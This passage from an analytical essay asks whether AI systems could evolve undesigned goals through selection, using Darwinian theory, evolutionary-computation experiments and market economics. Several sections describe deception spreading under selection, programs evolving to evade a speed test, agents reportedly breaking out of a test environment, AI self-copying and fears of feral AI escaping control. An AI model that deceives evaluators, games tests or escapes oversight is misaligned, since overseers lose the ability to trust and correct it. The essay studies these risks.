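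Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variants come from or who does the selecting, so they cover selective breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But the expectation of selfishness comes from evolution in the wild. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces roughly the opposite of selfishness.

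They describe what is missing using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places each population along several dimensions. These include how accurate copying is, whether small changes in a trait usually have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution on most dimensions, while others, such as empires, are marginal. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction.

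Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be some way from the clear cases. Companies borrow from one another, so traits pass between product lines as well as from one version to the next. New versions can also be large leaps, designed more or less from scratch. Above all, intelligent people guide both the production of variants and the choice among them, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choice more important. They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, using biologists' usual test of domestication, whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test because they mostly choose their own mates.

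Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, according to the paper. Whether a domesticated AI system is safe depends on what its breeders want. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

This is a good answer to the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone lead to selfish AI. It is less useful for judging intention, because the "directedness" that separates a breeder from blind nature covers several things. Breeders may control every mating and know exactly what they are looking for, yet still get something they never imagined. Boudry and Friederich give an example from potato breeding, in which new varieties sometimes turned out poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Nobody intended the poison, even though the potatoes were clearly domesticated.

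The two sides also use "selfish" differently. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system wants. Boudry and Friederich call an AI that understands its own situation selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. Hendrycks is mainly predicting effects, while Boudry and Friederich are mainly denying that AIs will have this goal. An agent that retains its contract by wearing customers down could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without having any interest in its own survival.

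### What competition rewards

Hendrycks's argument depends heavily on markets. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce outcomes that no competitor intended, but deny that these outcomes must be dangerous. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

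These cases show that a market can select for safety, but they depend on people noticing the failures. A crash is on the news the same day, but a firm can't tell from its figures whether a customer decided to stay or gave up trying to cancel.

The paper discusses two other differences between AI and these technologies. First, AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its possible failures in advance, as they can for a reactor. The paper replies that wide use also means many rounds of testing and many different criteria, none of which obviously favours selfishness. Second, AI systems are opaque even to the engineers who build them. The paper replies that breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance for most of history, and their selection still wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right, but it also means opacity makes unintended traits more likely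 even though the breeder still controls the selection.

A harder objection is that a capable AI might work out which traits its selectors want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so pretending cannot explain how the selfishness arose. They add that in a properly Darwinian version of the objection, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

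Deception can spread without any such motive, however, as a model by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, helps to show. In this model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. If y lists how common each program is, one generation changes it like this:

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

F contains each program's fitness, which people control, so they decide how much each program is copied. They don't control Q, which contains the probabilities that each program will design each possible successor.

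Suppose two equally useful programs each score 8 for usefulness, but one also exaggerates its results, which earns it 2 more points from the human evaluators. If copies are faithful and the programs start out equally common, the ratio of exaggerators to non-exaggerators grows by a factor of 10/8 each generation. After ten generations, exaggerators make up about 90% of the population. The evaluators approved every copy but wanted only usefulness, and the program need not have wanted anything.

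Harris proves more generally that evolution will select for both capability and deception if deception adds to fitness in this way. The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Without further assumptions, fitness could even fall towards zero. The model also doesn't include AIs communicating with each other or adjusting to how people behave.

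This answers the charge of circularity but not the point about designers noticing, since evaluators who discovered the exaggeration could stop rewarding it. Harris suggests basing copying on performance in an objective task instead of human judgement, which would leave the two programs in the example equally common and remove one way for an unintended trait to spread. But whatever does well on the task may still not be what people had in mind. Harris also shows that if fitness only partly tracks what is good for people, and there is no limit to how bad things can get for them, the outcome can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness.

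### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry equates the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios with the one between domesticated and feral evolution.

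But the comparison with domestic animals is less reassuring, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeders selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving them and escaping control.

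Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers have become far better than human players without becoming harder to control. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a wish to escape, but a system can become harder to check without wanting to be. For example, a system that learns to persuade customers may well also become better at persuading whoever reviews its transcripts, whereas skill at chess doesn't affect whether people can tell what the program is doing.

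Boudry made a shorter version of this case in a comment in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong because people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, so testing may miss a rare catastrophic failure. For example, if an agent does something disastrous in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it. Over a million conversations, the firm should expect about ten disasters.

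In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, based on outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. He is right about the history, but AI can spread faults on a larger scale. A dog's littermates may not share its hidden fault, while a firm can put an identical prompt into thousands of shops overnight. And if breeders have always judged by outward behaviour, they have always been liable to select for traits they didn't know about.

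### Whether customers are breeders

The most important disagreement about undesigned goals is over who counts as a selector. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, object that the domestication argument presumes central control. Anyone can easily copy and modify an openly available model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, while downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters.

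Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, even without a central programme. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless, often unconscious decisions by thousands of people. Since different people want different things, their choices should produce variety rather than convergence on one selfish type. If a platform selects for engagement, Boudry argues, the harm still comes from human intentions such as profit-making, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

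The argument from variety works only when the selectors want different things. People wanted dogs for herding, guarding, hunting and sitting on laps. But nearly every shop wants customers to stay, so thousands of independent shops could all push agents in the same direction.

The tobacco comparison is also modeled on methodical selection. A company that designs a cigarette to be addictive intends the addictiveness, but a shop that renews an agent because revenue went up intends the revenue and may have no idea how the agent got it. Boudry has already conceded that human selectors needn't intend the trait, since he allows that many breeders chose unconsciously. It would be more accurate to say that the *selection* came from human intentions.

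Whether consumer choice counts as control depends on what people are supposed to control. Each shop controls its own contract, and together the shops decide which agents last. But no shop can stop the firm from copying an agent, and a shop that dislikes how the agents are changing can do little except leave. So the shops strongly influence the agents but have little control over them, while the firm does have control if it reads its prompts.

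In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also argues that deception in the biological sense requires an interest. Even a moth's genes have interests, because their future numbers depend on whether the moth's markings fool predators. On this view, a deployed language model has no such interest, because its future copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That may be true of a model that a lab trains, releases and replaces, but it is false of the customer-service agents, because the firm copies the prompts of those that keep their contracts. By Boudry's standard for moths, a prompt that keeps customers by misleading them does have an interest.

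Boudry also maintains that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that their "goals" are narrow targets without any sense of self. A commenter on the essay offers a recent counterexample, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems simply do as programmed. But it doesn't show that the agents evolved a drive through selection, because training could have produced the behaviour without any competition among agents.

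### What control over copying can show

All parties agree that letting AI systems copy themselves and compete without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that selfish and domineering systems could well evolve then, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents. The parties also agree that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, since every imperfect attempt would favour the variants that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the authors' fear that AI could replace or at least dominate humanity.

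They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They say this makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible, though it isn't yet a consequence of evolution. They favor acting now, based on the precautionary principle that uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the possible damage is irreversible. Boudry thinks that principle has a poor record because it ignores the harm caused by not acting, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused far more often. Boudry adds that people still set the benchmarks in the systems that supposedly come closest to open-ended evolution, such as the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine.

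If Boudry is right that some person or company still controls the copying of every commercial agent, that controller can drop any agent with a trait they dislike. This control doesn't show that anyone foresaw the traits that lasted, because people can reject only what they notice. An undesigned goal could therefore arise and spread entirely within the breeder regime, and for now one is more likely to be found there.

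If people lost control of an AI, that wouldn't show that its goal was undesigned, either. A commenter on Boudry's essay remarks that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people shaped. Similarly, an agent that escaped and copied itself could still pursue a goal that an engineer wrote in its prompt.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it without something to measure. They propose assessing five properties of a deployed system:

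- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement or market performance exert selection pressure
- what access it has to the outside world, such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

Release would then depend on explicit conditions. For example, the system could not deploy itself without supervision or buy its own cloud computing, and shutdown tests would have to be specified in advance. Developers of high-impact systems would also have to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and other components.

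Such an assessment could show whether a system can evolve, and the lineage records would help show whether it has. To settle what anyone intended, the records would also need to include, for each round of copying, who approved it, what they had been told about the agents' behaviour, and which alternatives they turned down. For the customer-service firm, this might be one line in a log showing that the manager who approved the June copies had read the March complaints.

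## What evolutionary computation has produced

Researchers in evolutionary computation copy, vary and select programs or designs inside a computer, so they can record what was copied, which variants lost, what determined the winners and what people had hoped to get. A firm may never have kept such records. The experiments below used no language models, so they can show what selection can do, but not how often it will do it to prompts.

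### Selection for a score that people wrote

Engineers who use evolutionary computation usually write a fitness function, a score that determines how many copies each variant leaves. In 1994 Karl Sims used one to breed simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. A set of instructions specified each creature's body and the network that controlled its joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. After scoring them, the program kept the top fifth and replaced the rest with new creatures, built from altered copies or combinations of the survivors' instructions. Higher-scoring survivors had more offspring. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations.

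Sims scored walking by average speed over the ground, typically during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that the first creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims then let each creature collapse as far as it could before the program began measuring its speed. After that, creatures evolved that crawled, hopped or shuffled.

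Falling was a selected effect, because tall bodies spread through the speed they gained by falling. Sims intended the selection and its criterion, but not this trait. Falling was not a goal either, since a tower that has fallen has no second way of moving. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims describes some outtakes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". The creatures had no information about what Sims wanted, so they could not have been evading it, though "cheating" fits how their behavior felt to the experimenter.

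Lehman and colleagues collected many similar cases:

| What people wanted | What the score measured | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that jump | The greatest height of the centre of gravity | Tall towers that stand still |
| Creatures that jump (second attempt) | The greatest height of the block that started lowest | Tall poles that kick off and turn upside down |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that returns an empty list |
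| Repaired programs that don't run on and on | Tests passed, with a limit on processor use | Programs that sleep forever |
| A network that plays five-in-a-row | Games won | An opening move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory |

Anyone could tell what each search selected for by reading its scoring code, but predicting which traits will satisfy a score is much harder. The second attempt to evolve jumping failed even though the experimenter had just seen the first one fail.

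Another case in the collection looks more purposeful than any of these, but there is less reason to say that selection gave the behavior a function. The scoring code compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the code treated missing files, that candidate and its rivals all received perfect scores. Deleting the files therefore gave it no advantage over them, so the covariance between deletion and success in the Price equation would be roughly zero. If programs that delete files had later become common, selection for deletion would not explain it.

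Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, ran an evolutionary search on a real chip with cells that software can rewire. Each of the 50 candidates was an 1,800-bit string that configured a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside component. The equipment played ten half-second bursts in random order, and the score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents that the program chose by rank. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best one made no visible errors.

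The score ignored the sign of the difference, so it didn't matter which tone gave the high voltage. At generation 1,400 the lower tone mostly did, and by generation 2,800 the higher one did. The final circuit's ability to tell the tones apart is a selected effect, but its giving the high voltage for the higher tone is not, because the reverse would have scored just as well.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them badly damaged performance even though its output wasn't wired to anything. It may have influenced its neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. No engineer would have designed this, and Thompson had to intervene on the circuit to find it. Showing that selection kept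 these cells for what they contribute would require repeating the test on the circuit's ancestors, which is possible if the program saved their strings.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search that tried to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. The target was 25 kHz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise:

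score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The formula includes the ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency to reward a steady frequency. Below 60 Hz, only *a* counted. The equipment took 20 samples over two milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. Bird and Layzell checked part of this explanation. Such an aerial needs an extremely high input resistance, and many of the circuits that didn't oscillate behaved as if they had one. Their output voltage rose when a person's hand came near and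 fell again if the person was earthed.

If the explanation is right, the search selected for a strong output that looks steady for two milliseconds. Either generating a wave or relaying one from another source would produce that output. Picking up the radio signal would then be a selected effect that nobody intended, even though every term in the score was included for a sensible reason.

### Selection among programs that copy themselves

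*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system that had no written score. It began with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copies were sometimes imperfect. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper started to delete programs, mainly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray set these rules and decided how much processor time a program received for its size, but he did not reward programs for performing tasks.

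Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The ancestor measured its own length by searching for a marker at its end, the pattern 1110. A different marker, 1100, stood at the start of its copying routine. A single-bit error could turn 1100 into 1110. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instead of 80 and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run one another's code, so they could use a neighbour's routine. They had an advantage over the ancestor wherever the rules favoured small programs.

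The first parasite was an accident, but its descendants exist because their ancestors borrowed copying routines from hosts, so the borrowing is a selected effect. It is not also a goal, because a parasite doesn't try anything else when no host is within range. Its search fails, the errors move it up the reaper's queue, and it dies.

Some programs of 79 instructions became resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two copies of one such program, the parasite soon died out, though it could live alongside the original ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could coexist with the resistant program, but 14 other 51-instruction programs could not invade. Other programs took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. Ray set the mutation rate to zero in the ecological trials so that changes in numbers would reflect how existing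 programs affected one another, not the arrival of new ones.

Ray had at least considered parasites, since he wrote that the operating system's rules would determine whether relationships such as parasite and host were possible. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg go further and say that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. If so, anyone who builds such a system should expect parasites of some kind, though not this particular one.

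Programs in a later system, Avida, also copy themselves, but researchers can give them extra processing time for performing chosen tasks. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, once tried to stop a population from evolving to copy itself faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

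Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. Copying rates still rose, because programs now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test, and its exact copies weren't tested. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing, as the population ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

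The programs came to look slow in the test because selection favoured it. The change of inputs is good evidence for this, since a different trick took over once the inputs no longer revealed the test. The population got round the new test, but nothing suggests that any single program switched from one trick to the other. A firm that uses a fixed set of questions to decide which prompts to drop is following much the same procedure as Ofria's first version, and could get the same result even if no agent wants to deceive it.

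### A complex function and its controls

The most thorough of these experiments is probably the one in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues. They tested whether random mutation and selection could build a function that needs many parts. They chose EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever the bits match. Avida's programs have only one built-in logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, correctly combined with other instructions.

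The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could copy itself but perform no logic. Programs earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions. Either of the two simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU, the most complex, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, it appeared after 111 steps of genetic change, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful.

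They replaced each instruction in the first program that performed EQU with a blank one, one at a time. EQU failed after the loss of any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions, so selection had assembled much of EQU for other functions. They also examined the mutation just before EQU appeared, which had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed it in the program that had EQU, the function disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary and had not merely come before EQU by chance.

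Further runs tested the explanation by changing the rewards. In each of 36 environments, one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular simpler function was essential. That is 34%, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In another 50 populations only EQU was rewarded, and none of them evolved it. Unlike in the neutral control described earlier, selection continued in all these runs and only the rewards changed. The results show that selection for simpler functions made EQU possible. There is also evidence that selection then favoured EQU itself, since 20 of the 23 mutations that completed it would have been harmful if EQU had gone unrewarded.

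The evidence that EQU is a selected effect is about as strong as such evidence can be, but the effect is hardly undesigned, because the researchers chose EQU and rewarded programs for performing it. They didn't choose how the programs would perform it. The first programs to perform EQU needed between 17 and 43 instructions for it, and the researchers' own shortest version had 19. The count of 17 was too low, because that program had some redundancy and could lose certain parts without losing the function. This redundancy is the closest the EQU programs come to reaching an outcome by other means, but having a spare part already in place is much less than searching for a new way to perform the function.

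### By-products

With a complete history, researchers can also identify traits that spread without being useful. Before EQU appeared in the closely studied population, 15 of the 18 harmful mutations had reduced fitness by less than 3%. Lenski and colleagues suggest that these may have spread because useful mutations soon arose in the same programs.

The clearest by-product in the collection comes from Aevol, another system for digital evolution. Researchers let organisms secrete a molecule that benefited all their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion. Some kept them, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the second stage from the same starting population, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In those populations, the secretion genes often occupied the same stretch of code as genes needed for metabolism,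 so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. Selection for metabolism therefore preserved secretion as well. An auditor who saw only the surviving organisms might well have concluded that secretion persisted because cooperation benefited them.

Peter Krcah bred a simulated swimmer with a small "fin" on its back. The fin began as a large random block, and it is still there because Krcah's program could shrink and move body parts but never delete them. Its small size and out-of-the-way position come from selection, which favoured creatures that the fin didn't slow down.

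Some of Bird and Layzell's oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This dependence on the iron was probably a side effect of some starting condition, such as a stored charge, rather than something the circuits had evolved. When the computer reloaded a stopped circuit, the circuit worked again whether the iron was on or off, as long as the switches were set in the original order.

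A trait that looks useless isn't always a by-product, however. Evolved computer programs often fill up with junk code, which researchers can delete without changing what the programs do. The junk seems to have spread because it protects offspring. When a program contains more junk, random changes are more likely to hit it, so the working parts more often reach the next generation intact. Repetition could offer the same protection in a long prompt that a model rewrites at every copying. Deleting the repetition might not change the agent's behaviour today, even if the repetition had kept an important instruction from being lost.

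### New means to the same end

A few experiments seem to go further than the traits described so far and show a system finding another way when the first is blocked. In one, researchers used a search to collect movements that let a robot arm push or carry a small box to different places. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. The search found ways to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and stuck there. In another, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated arm. Evolution took five times as long as usual, but it produced a controller that repeatedly swung the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, turning the whole robot by inertia until it reached the target.

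These are new means to the same end, but the evolutionary search found them, not the controllers. The second controller evolved with the motor already dead, so whipping the elbow was its normal method. Its repeated attempts do show some persistence as defined earlier. Sims's light-following creatures also show some plasticity. The program scored them with the light in several places, and the best could follow it along any path, though others failed to turn when the light was in certain positions. But nobody blocked their usual way of moving to see whether they had another.

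One robot in the collection does pass this test. Antoine Cully and colleagues first used simulated evolution to build a catalogue of gaits for a six-legged robot, including one in which it walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. When the real robot suffered damage such as a broken leg, it tried gaits from the catalogue and in under two minutes found one that worked. A single machine reached the same outcome by a different route after damage ruled out the first. But the engineers chose the outcome and wrote the procedure for trying alternatives, so the robot's goal was designed.

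In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let selection determine more of the goal. Their simulated agents lived among edible plants and predators, and reproduced if they did well enough. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the evaluation. Nobody specified which situations should be rated highly. Agents whose evaluation network led them to learn useful behaviour left more offspring. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them.

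Ackley and Littman's work seems to offer the best early candidate for a goal that nobody designed. They built the machinery that makes an agent pursue whatever its evaluation network favours, but selection determined what the network favoured. An agent can also change its behaviour within its lifetime if an action stops improving its evaluations. However, the comparison between populations shows only that this arrangement helped them to last. To credit an individual agent with a goal, someone would need to block its usual route to a situation its network rates highly and see whether it learned another. Swapping two agents' evaluation networks and checking whether their aims were swapped too would also help.

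Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that people often describe in terms of motives. Each robot had a blue light and earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Food and poison were both large red lights, which the robots could tell apart only at close range. Under conditions that favoured altruism, the robots evolved to communicate where the food was, for example by lighting up when they reached it. Under competition, some populations evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots evolved to show blue at the poison. Others still lit up at the food but then drove behind it, where rivals couldn't see the light.

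Selection probably favoured these last robots' manoeuvre because it hid their light, and so the food, from competitors. The evidence doesn't yet show this conclusively, or that the robots wanted to keep the food secret. The account in Lehman and colleagues' collection is very short, rests partly on a personal communication and mentions no test. To test the role of competition, one could let the robots evolve without rivals and see whether they still ended up behind the food. To look for a goal, one could block the space behind the food and see whether a robot switched off its light or found another way to hide it.

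Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, gives three requirements for life: self-maintenance, open-ended adaptation, and agency, meaning the pursuit of goals that the system itself determines. Stepney concludes that no virtual system has yet met all three. A system could fall short on self-maintenance and still have goals, so this conclusion doesn't rule out goals in any particular system.

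### Good stories and ordinary runs

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories as a "greatest hits" collection. Most such stories had previously circulated by word of mouth, which tends to preserve the surprising ones, so the collection was selected for surprise. It establishes that these things happen, often in ways that experienced people failed to foresee, but not how frequently, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned. The researchers suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprise is.

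The original papers are better on this point, but some still leave gaps. Lenski and colleagues report how many populations evolved EQU under each set of rewards. Bird and Layzell report that half of their runs produced a proper oscillator, but say only that "some" circuits picked up radio signals. Anyone estimating the risk of an unintended trait needs to know how often such traits appeared at least as much as how often the runs produced the intended result.

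Retellings can also exaggerate results. According to Lehman and colleagues, Thompson's circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab and exploited peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson reported that the circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, and that outside this range the output flickered only a small fraction of the time. When he moved the final population to a different part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, another was within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

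Detailed studies support some of the anecdotes. In one Avida experiment, programs earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients and lost some for stepping off it. They could sense whether to turn but not where the trail ended, so even the best program was expected to take one step past the end. One population produced a program that stopped exactly at the end. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, traced how the mechanism worked and how it had evolved stage by stage, and found that the program counted its steps. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps should stop too soon on a longer trail, even if it appeared to detect the end of the first one.

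## Markets and users as selectors

Economists have long thought that markets select among firms much as evolutionary computation selects among candidates, except that no one person writes the rules of a market. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can fill with well-run firms even if none of their owners has any foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, every car still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might well call its drivers wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic appears there instead, though no driver has changed route.

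In Alchian's account, firms survive by making some profit, not the most possible, and they only need to do better than their actual competitors. Their motives matter so little that asking about them can mislead. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they haven't changed how many people they employ. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Asking agents why they write short answers would be equally unhelpful if short answers are common because the wordier agents are no longer in use.

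Alchian names imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. People copy whatever successful firms have in common, and sometimes they copy it badly and stumble on something better. He also points out that how common a behaviour becomes depends both on how likely firms are to try it (biased variation) and on how well it survives once they do (selection).

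Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, we can infer little from an agent having kept its contract for years until we know how many agents started.

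### Whether survivors maximise profit

Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, he held that a firm could base its decisions on habit, chance or anything else. Firms whose behaviour happened to match informed profit maximisation would prosper and expand, while the others would lose resources. Economists could therefore treat firms *as if* they maximised profit.

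In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) examined what would have to be true for this to work. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that in simple models of an evolving industry, the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

One problem is heredity. Selection can favour a way of setting prices only if firms stick to it. A firm that sets prices at random and hits on the best one this year will make money and expand, but next year it will charge something else. Its growth doesn't make good pricing more common, because it has no lasting habit to carry into its new branches.

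Market selection can also be too slow. If conditions change faster than unsuccessful firms disappear, the existing firms will be suited partly to conditions that no longer exist. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition between organisations takes a very long time to stabilise, and weaker strategies often survive if they become established early. Even a stable market may not favour profit-maximisers. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can sometimes outlast its rivals by giving up profit in a way that hurts them more.

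Both problems with Friedman's argument should be smaller for AI agents than for firms. A firm can copy a prompt exactly and replace a failed agent the same day. But, as with the order-number sentence, even an exact copy may stop working when the model changes.

### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents could inherit only a prompt. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every round, the agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. They started with 1,000 units each and left the market if their balance fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the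 rewriting model received information about payments, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran two markets and a neutral control, ten times each. The accuracy market charged agents 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for output. The token market charged one unit for each token of output, with no penalty for wrong answers. The control had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

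| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent with average accuracy lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that wrote an average number of tokens lost about 209 in the token market, so both would typically go bankrupt in about five rounds. By the end, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round in the accuracy market but still losing 60 in the token market. Some agents in the token market presumably wrote fewer than 100 tokens and made a profit, but others survived only because they lost money slowly and the market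 ran for just 25 rounds. Survival therefore required even less than Alchian's standard, which was to make a profit.

Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points without any selection. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or the rewriting model may tend to produce prompts that make agents write out more of their working. Subtracting the control's rise from the 57-point rise in the accuracy market leaves 28 points attributable to selection. This is probably an underestimate, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so any bias in the rewriting had fewer chances to affect accuracy than in the control.

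The comparison is fairer for the token market, which replaced 1.99 agents a round. Compared with the control, its final accuracy was 57 points lower and its answers were 223 tokens shorter, so selection seems to have overcome a rewriting bias that, if anything, pushed the other way. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. But the longer answers in the accuracy market can't be attributed to selection, because their final average of 443 tokens was not reliably higher than the control's 383 (p = 0.21).

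Late prompts from the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations", while those from the token market included "Do not write a single word" and "You exist only to compute and submit".

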